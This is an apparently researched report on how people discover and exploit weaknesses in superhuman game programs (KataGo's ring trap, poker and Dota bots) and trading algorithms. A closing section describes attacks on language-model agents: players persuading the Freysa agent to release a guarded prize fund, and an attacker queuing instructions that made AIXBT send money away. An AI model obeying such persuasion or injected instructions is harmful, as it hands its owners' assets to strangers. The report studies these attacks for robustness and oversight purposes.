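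Brown and Sandholm (2017) limited this problem to the first two of the four betting rounds. In later rounds, Libratus calculated a new reply to the exact bet. It also varied its own bet sizes at random by up to 8% from hand to hand so that its opponents had to keep adjusting. After each day's play, it checked which first-round bet sizes the professionals had used most and how far each was from a size already in its strategy. A supercomputer calculated replies to the most important ones overnight, and any that were ready by morning went into the next day's strategy. The program fixed its three most important weaknesses each night, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

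Most poker programs that learn from their opponents look for mistakes to exploit, which makes them exploitable themselves if the opponent changes tactics. Libratus mainly used the professionals' play to find where its own strategy needed work. The replies it added there were meant to be sound against any opponent, so the old weakness did not return when a professional changed tactics.

Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand). Its winnings came to about $1.8 million in chips, Spice (2017) reported in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*. It beat all four players individually. It also seems to have won at a faster rate later in the match. It was $459,154 ahead after 49,240 hands, at the end of the ninth day, which is about $9 a hand. Over the remaining hands it won more than $18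 a hand.

The faster winning rate fits Chou's account, but luck could easily have produced it. Brown and Sandholm's significance test implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand for the whole match, and about 180 for a single day. A day's winnings therefore varied by more than the program's average advantage. The professionals could not have told from one day's score whether a new idea worked, and some of the weaknesses that seemed to vanish overnight may never have existed.

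An earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, lost to four professionals over 13 days in 2015, and Communications of the ACM reports that the researchers scrapped it and started again. Libratus was better than Claudico in so many ways that the nightly repairs alone can't account for its success. Still, the professionals who played Libratus never found a weakness they could keep exploiting, despite about 720 person-hours of play and many more of analysis.

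### Hidden opponents and a fading exploit

All these players knew they were facing a machine. nadipity listed this among the advantages humans had over OpenAI Five, along with the ability to learn from one game to the next. DeepMind removed much of that advantage in 2019, when it entered AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in the game's public rankings. Opponents had agreed that they might face AlphaStar but did not know which games it was playing. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league. This is good evidence of skill against people playing normally, but much weaker evidence of how long the program would have withstood people trying to break it. An earlier version had beaten professionals in private and then lost its one live match.

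DeepMind also prepared AlphaStar differently, in a league where some programs were trained to beat particular others, so part of the search for weaknesses took place before any human played. Without an open trial like Arena, it is hard to say how well that worked.

Chess has a much longer history. Strong players used to beat computers by playing quietly for advantages that would appear only after more moves than the program could search ahead. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games this way against the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and drew the match 4–4. In 2006 he played a later version and won none of six games. The approach had been common knowledge for years, and no single patch ended it. Programs searched deeper and evaluated positions better until they could detect the advantages humans were building.

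### Why the one-on-one bot fell first

The amount of exposure does not explain the results. Players found three kinds of exploit against the one-on-one bot in roughly 170 person-hours. In the Arena, teams spent about 10,000 person-hours on games they played to the end, at half an hour per game, and found one strategy that a team could repeat many times.

How easily people could test an idea probably matters more. One person could test a trick on the one-on-one bot in a few minutes and immediately try again. Against OpenAI Five, the same test needed five skilled people and a much longer game, and if it failed, either the plan or a player's mistake could have been the cause. Poker hands are quick, but luck makes it hard to tell whether a trick worked. In both cases, people learned less from each hour of play.

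Training also made a difference, though it's hard to say how much. OpenAI Five had practised in a wider range of situations, and the five-a-side game is more varied. OpenAI had predicted in 2017 that its bot's weaknesses in the one-on-one game wouldn't count as exploits in the full game, because a program would have to cope with such things routinely. Some of the weaknesses that remained in 2019 were in the scripts, which self-play could not improve.

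Libratus is the only one of the three whose owners kept repairing it during the trial, and the only one against which no exploit is known to have lasted. But it had just four opponents, who shared their discoveries with nobody else. OpenAI Five faced thousands of teams, but OpenAI withdrew it after a long weekend. Dozens of professionals practised against the one-on-one bot in the months after the championship, and OpenAI saw them learn from it and adapt to it. The public never had that much time with OpenAI Five, so nobody knows whether ordinary teams could eventually have copied the ten-win strategy.

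## How did amateurs come to beat superhuman Go programs?

In Go, a computer search found the weakness first and people then learned to use it, whereas people found the Dota 2 bots' weaknesses by playing against them. The Go program was KataGo, which David Wu released for free in 2019 and which normally beats the best human players. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised against it and analysed their games with it for about three years, apparently without finding a reliable way to win, when researchers published an attack in November 2022. An amateur reported a win about a month later, and news of a much more convincing series of games came two months after that.

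| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | Wu releases KataGo |
| 2020 or 2021 | Wu learns that Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones |
| November 2022 | Researchers publish their first attack, which depends on a technicality in the scoring rules |
| About December 2022 | An amateur reports beating a weak KataGo bot with a ring trap |
| Mid-December 2022 | Wu adds ring positions to KataGo's training |
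| February 2023 | Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against a strong KataGo bot make the news |
| April 2023 | A Go teacher demonstrates the trap on YouTube |
| May 2023 to May 2024 | KataGo's new networks resist the old attacks but lose to retrained ones |
| July 2026 | Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beats KataGo 2–1 with a handicap |

### A known mistake that nobody could use

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

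In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, started by RobertJasiek, Wu recalled that the misjudgement of ring-shaped groups first came to light "in like 2020 or 2021". He tested other Go programs at the time and found the same mistake. To exploit it, an opponent has to create such a position in a real game, where large rings are rare, and nobody knew that a player could do this on purpose and win consistently. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed that it could be done in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, although they had not heard of the weakness when they began.

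KataGo's three years of public use probably overstate how much people tried to exploit it. It had far more users than OpenAI's one-on-one bot, but perhaps very few of them were looking for a trick. The bot's visitors set out to beat it, whereas people who use a program to improve their own game have little reason to try moves that would lose to a human.

### How the search worked

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to look ahead through possible continuations. Programmers measure the search in visits, each one step of looking ahead. Wang and colleagues estimated that the version they attacked was already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

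The researchers worked with a frozen copy of KataGo, whose policy never changed. They could give its network any board position and see the output, but they did not use the weights, the internal numbers that determine what the network does. They then trained a much smaller program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started with random play and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

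The researchers first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo, because a beginner that loses every game to a superhuman opponent learns little from the results. They could do this because KataGo's old networks are public. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

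Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. With KataGo's search switched off, the adversary won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules in use, a few stray enemy stones were enough to cancel the points for a large area that KataGo controlled. According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), some Go players dismissed the attack because it seemed to rely on quirks of one set of rules. The attack also failed when KataGo searched with as few as 32 visits.

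The researchers patched their copy with a rule that prevented it from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers ran the same kind of search against the patched copy, and this time it found the ring trap. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later put it at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute.

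The new adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Extra search clearly helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. When the researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

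The adversary beat KataGo through an exploit rather than skill at Go, and it played badly against people. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Members of the public played more than 2,300 games against it online over a month, and it ended up ranked about 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

### The ring trap

The trap starts with a small group of the attacker's stones in an area that KataGo is likely to control. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones link up into a closed ring. The small group looks doomed, so KataGo leaves it on the board and plays elsewhere. Meanwhile, the attacker builds a wall around the outside of the ring. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties, but KataGo still treats it as safe. When the attacker fills the last liberty, they capture the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

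In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began setting up the ring at move 20 and surrounding it at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The simplest defence is to capture the small group inside the ring first, which Tseng and colleagues describe as trivial for a human.

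Wu's explanation is that the network counts liberties by passing a running total from each stone to its neighbours. This works for a chain with two ends, but a ring has no ends, so the total can keep going round and add the same liberties again. The network might then count twelve or eighteen liberties for a ring that has six, and a group with that many would be safe.

There is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the mistake. Researchers can often correct the evaluation by changing a single stone so that the ring no longer closes, even when the change makes almost no difference to the game. In one position that Tseng and colleagues constructed, Black was winning, but their own program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. The evidence for the double counting is weaker, and Wu replied "Definitely it's not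 proven!" when RobertJasiek asked him how he could know what went on inside the network.

### From game records to a human method

Players on the Online Go Server forum studied positions from the adversary's games and tried to work out a method. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player got KataGo to give up a large group but lost the game because the group wasn't big enough to change the result. Another later announced "I did it!" after a full win. This is probably the win that a user in RobertJasiek's thread attributed to a 5-kyu player, an intermediate amateur, about two months before Pelrine's results became news. The bot used only 50 visits per move, so it may not have been superhuman.

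Pelrine's results are much stronger evidence. He was a strong amateur on Wang and colleagues' team who learned the trap by studying records of the adversary's games, and he played without computer help. On KGS, another online Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that had no connection with the team and was the strongest bot available there at the time. *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, shows that he captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

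He also beat the same bot after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A top human player with a nine-stone advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. The team's account, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), dates Pelrine's defeat of KataGo to 2022, so it isn't clear whether Pelrine or the forum player was first.

The trap also worked on other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. The adversary did far worse against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These figures come from different search settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Pelrine had learned something more general. The adversary kept predicting KataGo's replies whichever program it faced, while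 a person who understands the trap can adjust when the opponent does something unexpected.

Other players have since used the trap against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Tencent, the Chinese company that owns FineArt, does not publish the program's code. Wang and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could therefore develop an exploit by experimenting without limit on an open program, then use it against a closed one.

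By April 2023, Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher, was demonstrating the trap on YouTube. The exploit had taken about five months to spread after the first paper, compared with about three years in which nobody is known to have found it. It needed no special equipment and, unlike the winning strategy against OpenAI Five, no teammates.

### Patches and retrained attacks

KataGo was still being trained throughout, so Wu could repair it. In mid-December 2022 he began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. He took the positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits.

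In early 2023 Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that KataGo was "probably still quite exploitable". The network had mostly learned to recognise a doomed ring only a few moves before the capture, so an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable before then. He expected the network to learn these earlier positions over the following months.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the patched networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but they now formed along the side of the board instead of in the corner.

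Tseng and colleagues examined whether any reasonable defence would hold. They tested Wu's method on later networks, and also tried a longer contest between attacker and defender and a different kind of neural network. The table gives the main results, with earlier ones for comparison. The compute column shows the total compute used to train the attacker, including any older attacker it was built from, as a share of the total used to train the defender.

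| Defender | Attack | Attack compute / defence compute | Attacker's win rate (defender's visits per move) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring trap | 10% | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring trap | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring trap | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
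| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Tenth attack in the series | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring trap | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Different kind of network | Retrained ring trap | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

Wu's method, the first of the defences, repeatedly stopped the attack it was aimed at. In the "gift" attack, the adversary got KataGo to give up two stones expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from doing so. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this attack and of the latest ring trap. The May 2024 network won all 200 test games against the gift attack, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But a new attacker learned to beat that network by making the ring bigger,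 after only 293 GPU-days of extra training. This was less than 1% of the compute used to train the network, although the attacker also benefited from the 3,378 GPU-days spent training its predecessor.

The computation needed for an attack did not clearly rise with each round of patching. The extra training for the main ring attack took 1,155 GPU-days against the May 2023 network, 1,098 against the December 2023 network and 293 against the May 2024 network. The researchers thought the second run had been unusually slow, partly because of how they had organised the training, so the drop doesn't mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat.

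For the second defence, the researchers trained attackers and defenders in alternation for nine rounds. Each defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time with a moderate amount of search, but one more round of attack training produced an opponent that beat it. The defence still made attacks harder. A separate attacker trained with less compute did well at 512 visits but won only 4% of games at 4,096. The training also reduced the defender's ordinary playing strength somewhat, and it lost 66% of games to the undefended KataGo of 2022 at equal search.

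A defender could in principle keep finding attacks and training against them until none were left. But finding the attacks is difficult, and in this experiment it took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A defender who wants to train against unknown attacks has to do that search, while an attacker only needs to find one that the defender missed.

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo's convolutional network encouraged the mistaken way of counting, because it moves information across the board in small steps between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained a new program from scratch. The program won two of three games against professionals. It lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, and 78% to a retrained one. The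 high compute ratio in the table is misleading because this program had received far less training than KataGo. Retraining the adversary took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the program. The result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness, and the researchers suspect that self-play is at least partly responsible.

Pelrine tried to copy the new attacks by hand, which gives a rare count of human attempts against patched systems. The gift attack worked when KataGo was not searching but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. A year of patches had made the ring attack much harder for a person to copy than the original, and he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The larger ring, which a program found, was easier to imitate, and he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

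The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, the month KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks, so their results don't show whether the trap still works on the networks of 2025 and 2026. Each patched network they tested lost to a retrained attack, so a new network could beat the old ring attacks and still have the weakness. A convincing test would need an attacker trained against the new network, or skilled people with plenty of time to look for a variation.

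### Did people really beat the machine?

The wins started an argument about who deserved the credit. Some critics thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo, because a program had found the strategy, using much the same training method as KataGo and a substantial fraction of its compute. They compared this to querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw, and doubted that someone who won a game that way would really have beaten him.

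Others replied that chess players already prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Nobody could memorise a reply to every possible Go position, so Pelrine had to extract a general idea from the adversary's games and apply it to new positions on his own, as players do with a human coach's advice.

The critics also suggested that the flaw might be specific to KataGo, since the adversary rarely beat other programs. Wu answered that he had checked test positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. He thought the adversary did poorly against other programs mainly because it had trained only against KataGo. The critic who had made this point withdrew it. On whether KataGo was still superhuman, Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

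Pelrine's games are good evidence that a person can quickly learn to carry out an exploit against a superhuman program, but not that people would have found the exploit quickly by themselves. A program found it, using 2,223 GPU-days of computation, after KataGo's human users had apparently missed it for three years. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that human overseers could find such flaws unaided.

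### Shin Jin-seo's three games

Shin Jin-seo took a very different approach when he played KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. The three-game match marked ten years since the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Shin received a two-stone handicap, so he started each game with two stones already on the board. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026).

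He lost the first game on 17 July, resigning at move 245, as DoNews reported in *申真谞受让两子不敌KataGo，首局245手投子*. He switched to a more cautious plan for the second game on 19 July. He opened with the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated sequence that settles a large part of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, though he said afterwards that at one stage he had believed he was losing.

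Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, and a professional used it to beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer program. But Wu had long since added many of its variations to KataGo's training, and 羊城晚报 describes Shin's choice of it as a way to shrink the contested area rather than an attempt to trigger a mistake.

Shin won the third game on 21 July by 11.5 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), describes a quiet game in which he followed his plan to avoid fights and protect his territory. Within five days he had lost, changed his strategy and won twice. Three games are too few to be sure that he won because of the new strategy, but few people in the Go world had expected him to win the match. KataGo had won its earlier two-stone games against professionals overwhelmingly.

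Neither account mentions a ring trap. Protecting an early lead and avoiding complications would also be sensible against a strong human, so Shin's wins look like the result of skill and good planning rather than an exploit. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it three years earlier. Pelrine, an amateur, won after giving a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap, while Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap from KataGo. The programs were different and three years apart, but the contrast gives some idea of how much more the ring trap helped than ordinary strength did.

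The match also limited KataGo, which had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Shin had five hours per game plus a 30-second overtime allowance. According to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated report, KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards. Wang and colleagues' figure of more than an hour for 10 million visits implies at most about 55,000 visits in 20 seconds on the hardware they had in mind. KataGo's speed in Seoul may have differed considerably, but even a hundredth of that number would be well above the 128 visits at which they rated the 2022 network superhuman. The time limit probably weakened KataGo somewhat without bringing it down to human level.

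## How quickly do traders find predictable trading algorithms?

Someone who finds a weakness in a trading program can take money from its owner for as long as the weakness lasts. Traders therefore have more reason than game players to look for weaknesses and keep them secret. Most of the evidence comes from court cases and public ledgers that record every trade. In the best-documented case, two Norwegians worked out how a share-pricing program behaved, apparently after only a few trades, then exploited it for months.

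### Two day traders and a pricing program

Timber Hill, part of an American brokerage group, ran a program that quoted prices for shares on the Oslo stock exchange. For most of the day, it offered to buy each share at one price, the bid, and sell it at a slightly higher price, the ask, aiming to earn the difference. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They traded through internet brokers and ended each day with no shares. They did not know each other.

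Both traders noticed the same flaw, which Norway's Supreme Court describes in its judgment (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). In some shares that few people traded, the program moved its bid and ask after every trade, however small. If someone bought a handful of shares, it withdrew the rest of its offer and raised its asking price. According to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was fairly obvious: "After acting against it a few times ..."

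The judgment gives no order prices, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the program offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 100, and moves both prices by half a krone after each trade.

| Trade | Program's bid / ask before the trade | Trader's cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 1,000 shares | 99.00 / 100.00 | −100,000 |
| Buy 10 shares, five times | From 99.50 / 100.50 to 101.50 / 102.50 | −5,075 |
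| Sell 600 shares | 102.00 / 103.00 | +61,200 |
| Sell 450 shares | 101.50 / 102.50 | +45,675 |

The trader makes 1,800 kroner before commission. The strategy works because buying 10 shares raises the price by as much as selling 600 lowers it. A trader who bought the first 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back at 99.50 would lose 500 kroner. The five small purchases are a form of strategic teaching, as in the laboratory duopoly.

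Larsen and Veiby also ran the sequence in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else's order disrupted the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, and Larsen with 30 between 9 January and 14 March 2008. Veiby's gross gains were 243,000 kroner and Larsen's were 156,442. The total was worth roughly $75,000 at the time and averaged about 5,500 kroner per instance.

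The judgment doesn't give the date when Timber Hill's program began quoting these shares, so the number of days it took to find the exploit is unknown. Larsen's remark suggests that it took very few attempts. The dates of the charges also suggest quick discovery, since a second person was using the same exploit, without help, within seven weeks of the first charged trade.

Stopping them took much longer. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms from December 2007, and in February the exchange assigned an investigator. On 14 March, the price of one of the shares swung so much that the exchange suspended trading in it. Kjøde (2010), the exchange's head of investigations, reports in the presentation *Robotsaken* that staff examined well over 100 instances in three shares. Veiby's last charged trade came more than two weeks after the suspension.

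### Why the Supreme Court acquitted them

A court in Oslo convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and confiscated 270,000 kroner in all. An appeals court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

The judges agreed that the trades fit the wording of the ban on market manipulation, because the small purchases created an artificial price and gave a misleading signal of demand. But the majority held that the wording covered more than lawmakers had meant to punish. Expert witnesses had testified that the market generally accepted such trading. The two men had traded openly, given no false information and done little harm to anyone except Timber Hill, which had since stopped adjusting its prices in this way. Judge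 Webster, who wrote the main opinion, reached this result with some doubt.

Webster also pointed out that a firm might reasonably choose a program that others can sometimes exploit, because a better one could cost more than the losses it would prevent. The laboratory results give this some support, since the program that earned the most was one that people had learned to exploit. Punishing traders for adapting to a program's known behavior would protect the firm from the consequences of its choice.

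The dissenting judges thought the men should have reported the flaw to the regulator. They also rejected the argument that Timber Hill was simply a bad trader, because a person who traded so badly would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program carried on until somebody responsible for it noticed. This is a good explanation of how an exploit that took a few trades to find could last four months.

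### Orders placed to be cancelled

Larsen and Veiby paid for every share they ordered, but a spoofer misleads other traders with orders he intends to cancel. Exchanges publish an order book, a list of the prices and quantities at which people are offering to buy and sell, and many trading programs use it to predict price changes. If a spoofer places a large sell order, these programs tend to lower their own prices. He then buys cheaply with a small, genuine order and cancels the large one before anybody accepts it. He can then do the same in the other direction.

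Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, had a programmer write software to do this. It ran for about ten weeks from August 2011 and earned him about $1.4 million. The software repeated a cycle of large and small orders tens of thousands of times, and each cycle took about two-thirds of a second, according to the federal appeals court in Chicago, which upheld his conviction in 2017. American and British regulators announced penalties against him in July 2013, almost two years after the trading stopped.

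Navinder Sarao lasted much longer. Working from his parents' house in London, he spoofed the market in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for about five years from 2009. American authorities alleged that his orders contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators studied the crash closely, but the police did not arrest Sarao until April 2015. He later admitted to illegal gains of at least $12.8 million.

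Coscia made about $140,000 a week and Sarao roughly a third of that. Their cases show how long a profitable practice can continue, but little about how long it takes to discover one. Spoofing is older than automated trading, so neither man had to discover the basic idea. They did have to learn which orders would move the market, which may have taken years of practice that are not part of the offence.

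### Bots on a public ledger

Much more of the process is visible on Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network. Proposed transactions usually wait in a public pool. About every 12 seconds, a computer called a validator adds a batch of them, called a block, to a permanent ledger. Trading bots scan the pool for opportunities. When a sandwich bot detects a pending purchase of a token, it buys the token first, waits for that purchase to raise the price, and then sells. Profits from choosing the order of transactions are called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

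Anyone can send a transaction as bait and see how the bots react. The ledger records the time and amount of the result, so large losses are hard to hide. Even so, *MEV Bot Incident Analysis*, by the security company CertiK, identified only six exploits of such bots in the year to April 2023. They cost the owners $27.5 million, 92% of it in one case.

That case involved two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They exploited the bots' predictable sandwich trading together with a flaw in MEV-Boost, software from the research organisation Flashbots that most Ethereum validators use. With MEV-Boost, specialists assemble the blocks and validators sell them the space. A relay between them shows the validator only the block's header, which is a summary of the block. Once the validator has signed the header, which commits it to publishing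 the block unchanged, the relay releases the contents.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the brothers ran their own validators and sent eight bait transactions. The bots prepared sandwich trades around them. In one, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25, expecting to sell them at a profit moments later. The brothers' validator returned a signed header with two fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents anyway. The brothers then published a different block, interrupting the sandwiches and taking the bots' money. Prosecutors put the loss at $25 million, while Flashbots' *Post mortem* puts it at about $20 million.

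The columnist Matt Levine, quoted in *The Great MEV Heist* (2024), compared this to hacking into a stock exchange to reverse somebody's trades, which he considered worse than tricking a trading firm with spoof orders. The comparison fits the relay better than the bots, but the brothers stole no password and changed none of the relay's code. The relay released the block because its rules allowed it to, so the brothers exploited both systems rather than breaking in.

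### Months of preparation, 12 seconds of execution

The brothers took the money in about 12 seconds, the time allotted to one block. *The Great MEV Heist* reports that, according to the indictment, they launched the scheme in December 2022 after months of planning. They used test transactions to learn what attracted the bots. CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024) reports that they set up 16 validators and targeted three traders. The prosecution's claims about the planning are allegations, but the ledger and Flashbots provide exact times for the later events.

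| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 March 2023 | The brothers register a validator |
| 2 April, 23:29 | They request the header and carry out the exploit |
| 3 April, 06:11 | First public post about it |
| 3 April, 07:47 | The relay's operators switch it off |
| 3 April, 08:28 | An outside analyst finishes reconstructing the exploit |
| 3 April, 10:06 | Developers release a patch |

The first known exploit of this flaw came about six and a half months after validators began using MEV-Boost in September 2022, though the flaw may have been in the code for less time than that. Developers produced a patch in less than 11 hours, partly because the evidence was public and the loss was obvious, unlike the small losses that Timber Hill's program suffered in Oslo.

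That evening the relay operators found a related weakness that the first patch hadn't fixed. A validator could ask for a block's contents too late in its turn, so the operators introduced a two-second deadline. Some honest validators then missed their turns, and the operators extended the deadline to three seconds. Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) count five patches in the days after the exploit and report that these, combined with ordinary network delays and validators' own strategies, briefly destabilised Ethereum on 6 April.

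According to Miller's *Disclosure*, the exploiter privately reported another weakness on 21 April. The only condition was that the exploiter's nickname be changed from "sandwich the ripper" to "low-carb-crusader". Flashbots' logs showed that nobody had used this second method. A record of losses would therefore have missed at least one exploit found by the people who had studied the system most closely.

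The criminal case lasted much longer than the repairs. Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024, and a jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and the related charges. Fraud requires a false statement that matters to its recipient, and the zeros in the header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) also quotes Clarke describing Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

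Clarke did not decide whether the conduct was right or whether it broke another law. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that he based his reasoning partly on the absence of market rules prohibiting it. The Norwegian judges were dealing with a regulated exchange and had to find an unwritten exception to its rules. The criminal law gave the owner of the exploited program little protection in either case.

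Bots could still be baited in June 2026, when somebody lured Jaredfromsubway, one of Ethereum's best-known sandwich bots, into a trap and drained it. *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) puts the loss at about $7.5 million, while *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку* (Antipov, 2026) puts it at $15 million. The bot had been exploiting other people's trades for years, but its owner may have patched it many times, so those years are not the lifetime of a single fixed policy.

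### Agents that run on language models

People can fool a conventional trading bot only through trades or a flaw in the software around it, but they can also try to persuade an agent built on a language model. In a public contest in November 2024, players tried to make Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency prize fund, break its instruction never to release the money. They paid a fee for each message and could read everyone else's attempts. The 482nd message succeeded after about a week, and its sender, one of 195 participants, won roughly $47,000.

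This count of attempts before a first success is unusually exact. But the fees discouraged casual experiments, and the failures were public, so the winner could learn from hundreds of them. Someone working alone against a private agent wouldn't pay those fees or be able to learn from other people's failures.

A larger loss came in March 2025, when AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets and had its own wallet, sent a stranger about $106,000 in cryptocurrency. Its maintainer said that the attacker had broken into the agent's control panel and queued instructions there. Neither agent lost its money through a bad trade, so these cases are weak evidence of how quickly people like Larsen and Veiby could learn to exploit a language-model trader.

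### Why successful traders keep quiet

A trading exploit usually gets worse when other people learn it, unlike the ring trap in Go, which works just as well after a teacher demonstrates it on YouTube, at least until someone patches the program. The Timber Hill method depended on almost nobody else trading the share for a few minutes, and a second trader trying it at the same moment could have ruined it for both. Publicity would also have alerted the firm. Larsen and Veiby each had to find the flaw independently, and there is no sign that either taught it to anyone.

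On Ethereum, exploiters also have to hide from bots that copy any profitable transaction they see in the public pool, replace the sender's address with their owner's, and pay to go first. *The Great MEV Heist* describes two attempts to rescue money from vulnerable programs in 2020. In one, the rescuers used the public pool and a bot took the $12,000 they were trying to save. In the other, they sent their transaction privately to someone who could put it directly into a block, and saved $9.6 million. A bot can therefore use an exploit before its finder does, unless the finder keeps the transaction private. The Peraire-Buenos avoided this risk by publishing the block themselves.

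Owners also have reasons to stay quiet, since a public complaint reveals the weakness and may draw attention to their own trading. *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* (Pearl, 2026) reports that only one of the three operators whose bots the Peraire-Buenos exploited came forward as an alleged victim. In Oslo, the exchange's surveillance system raised the alarm.

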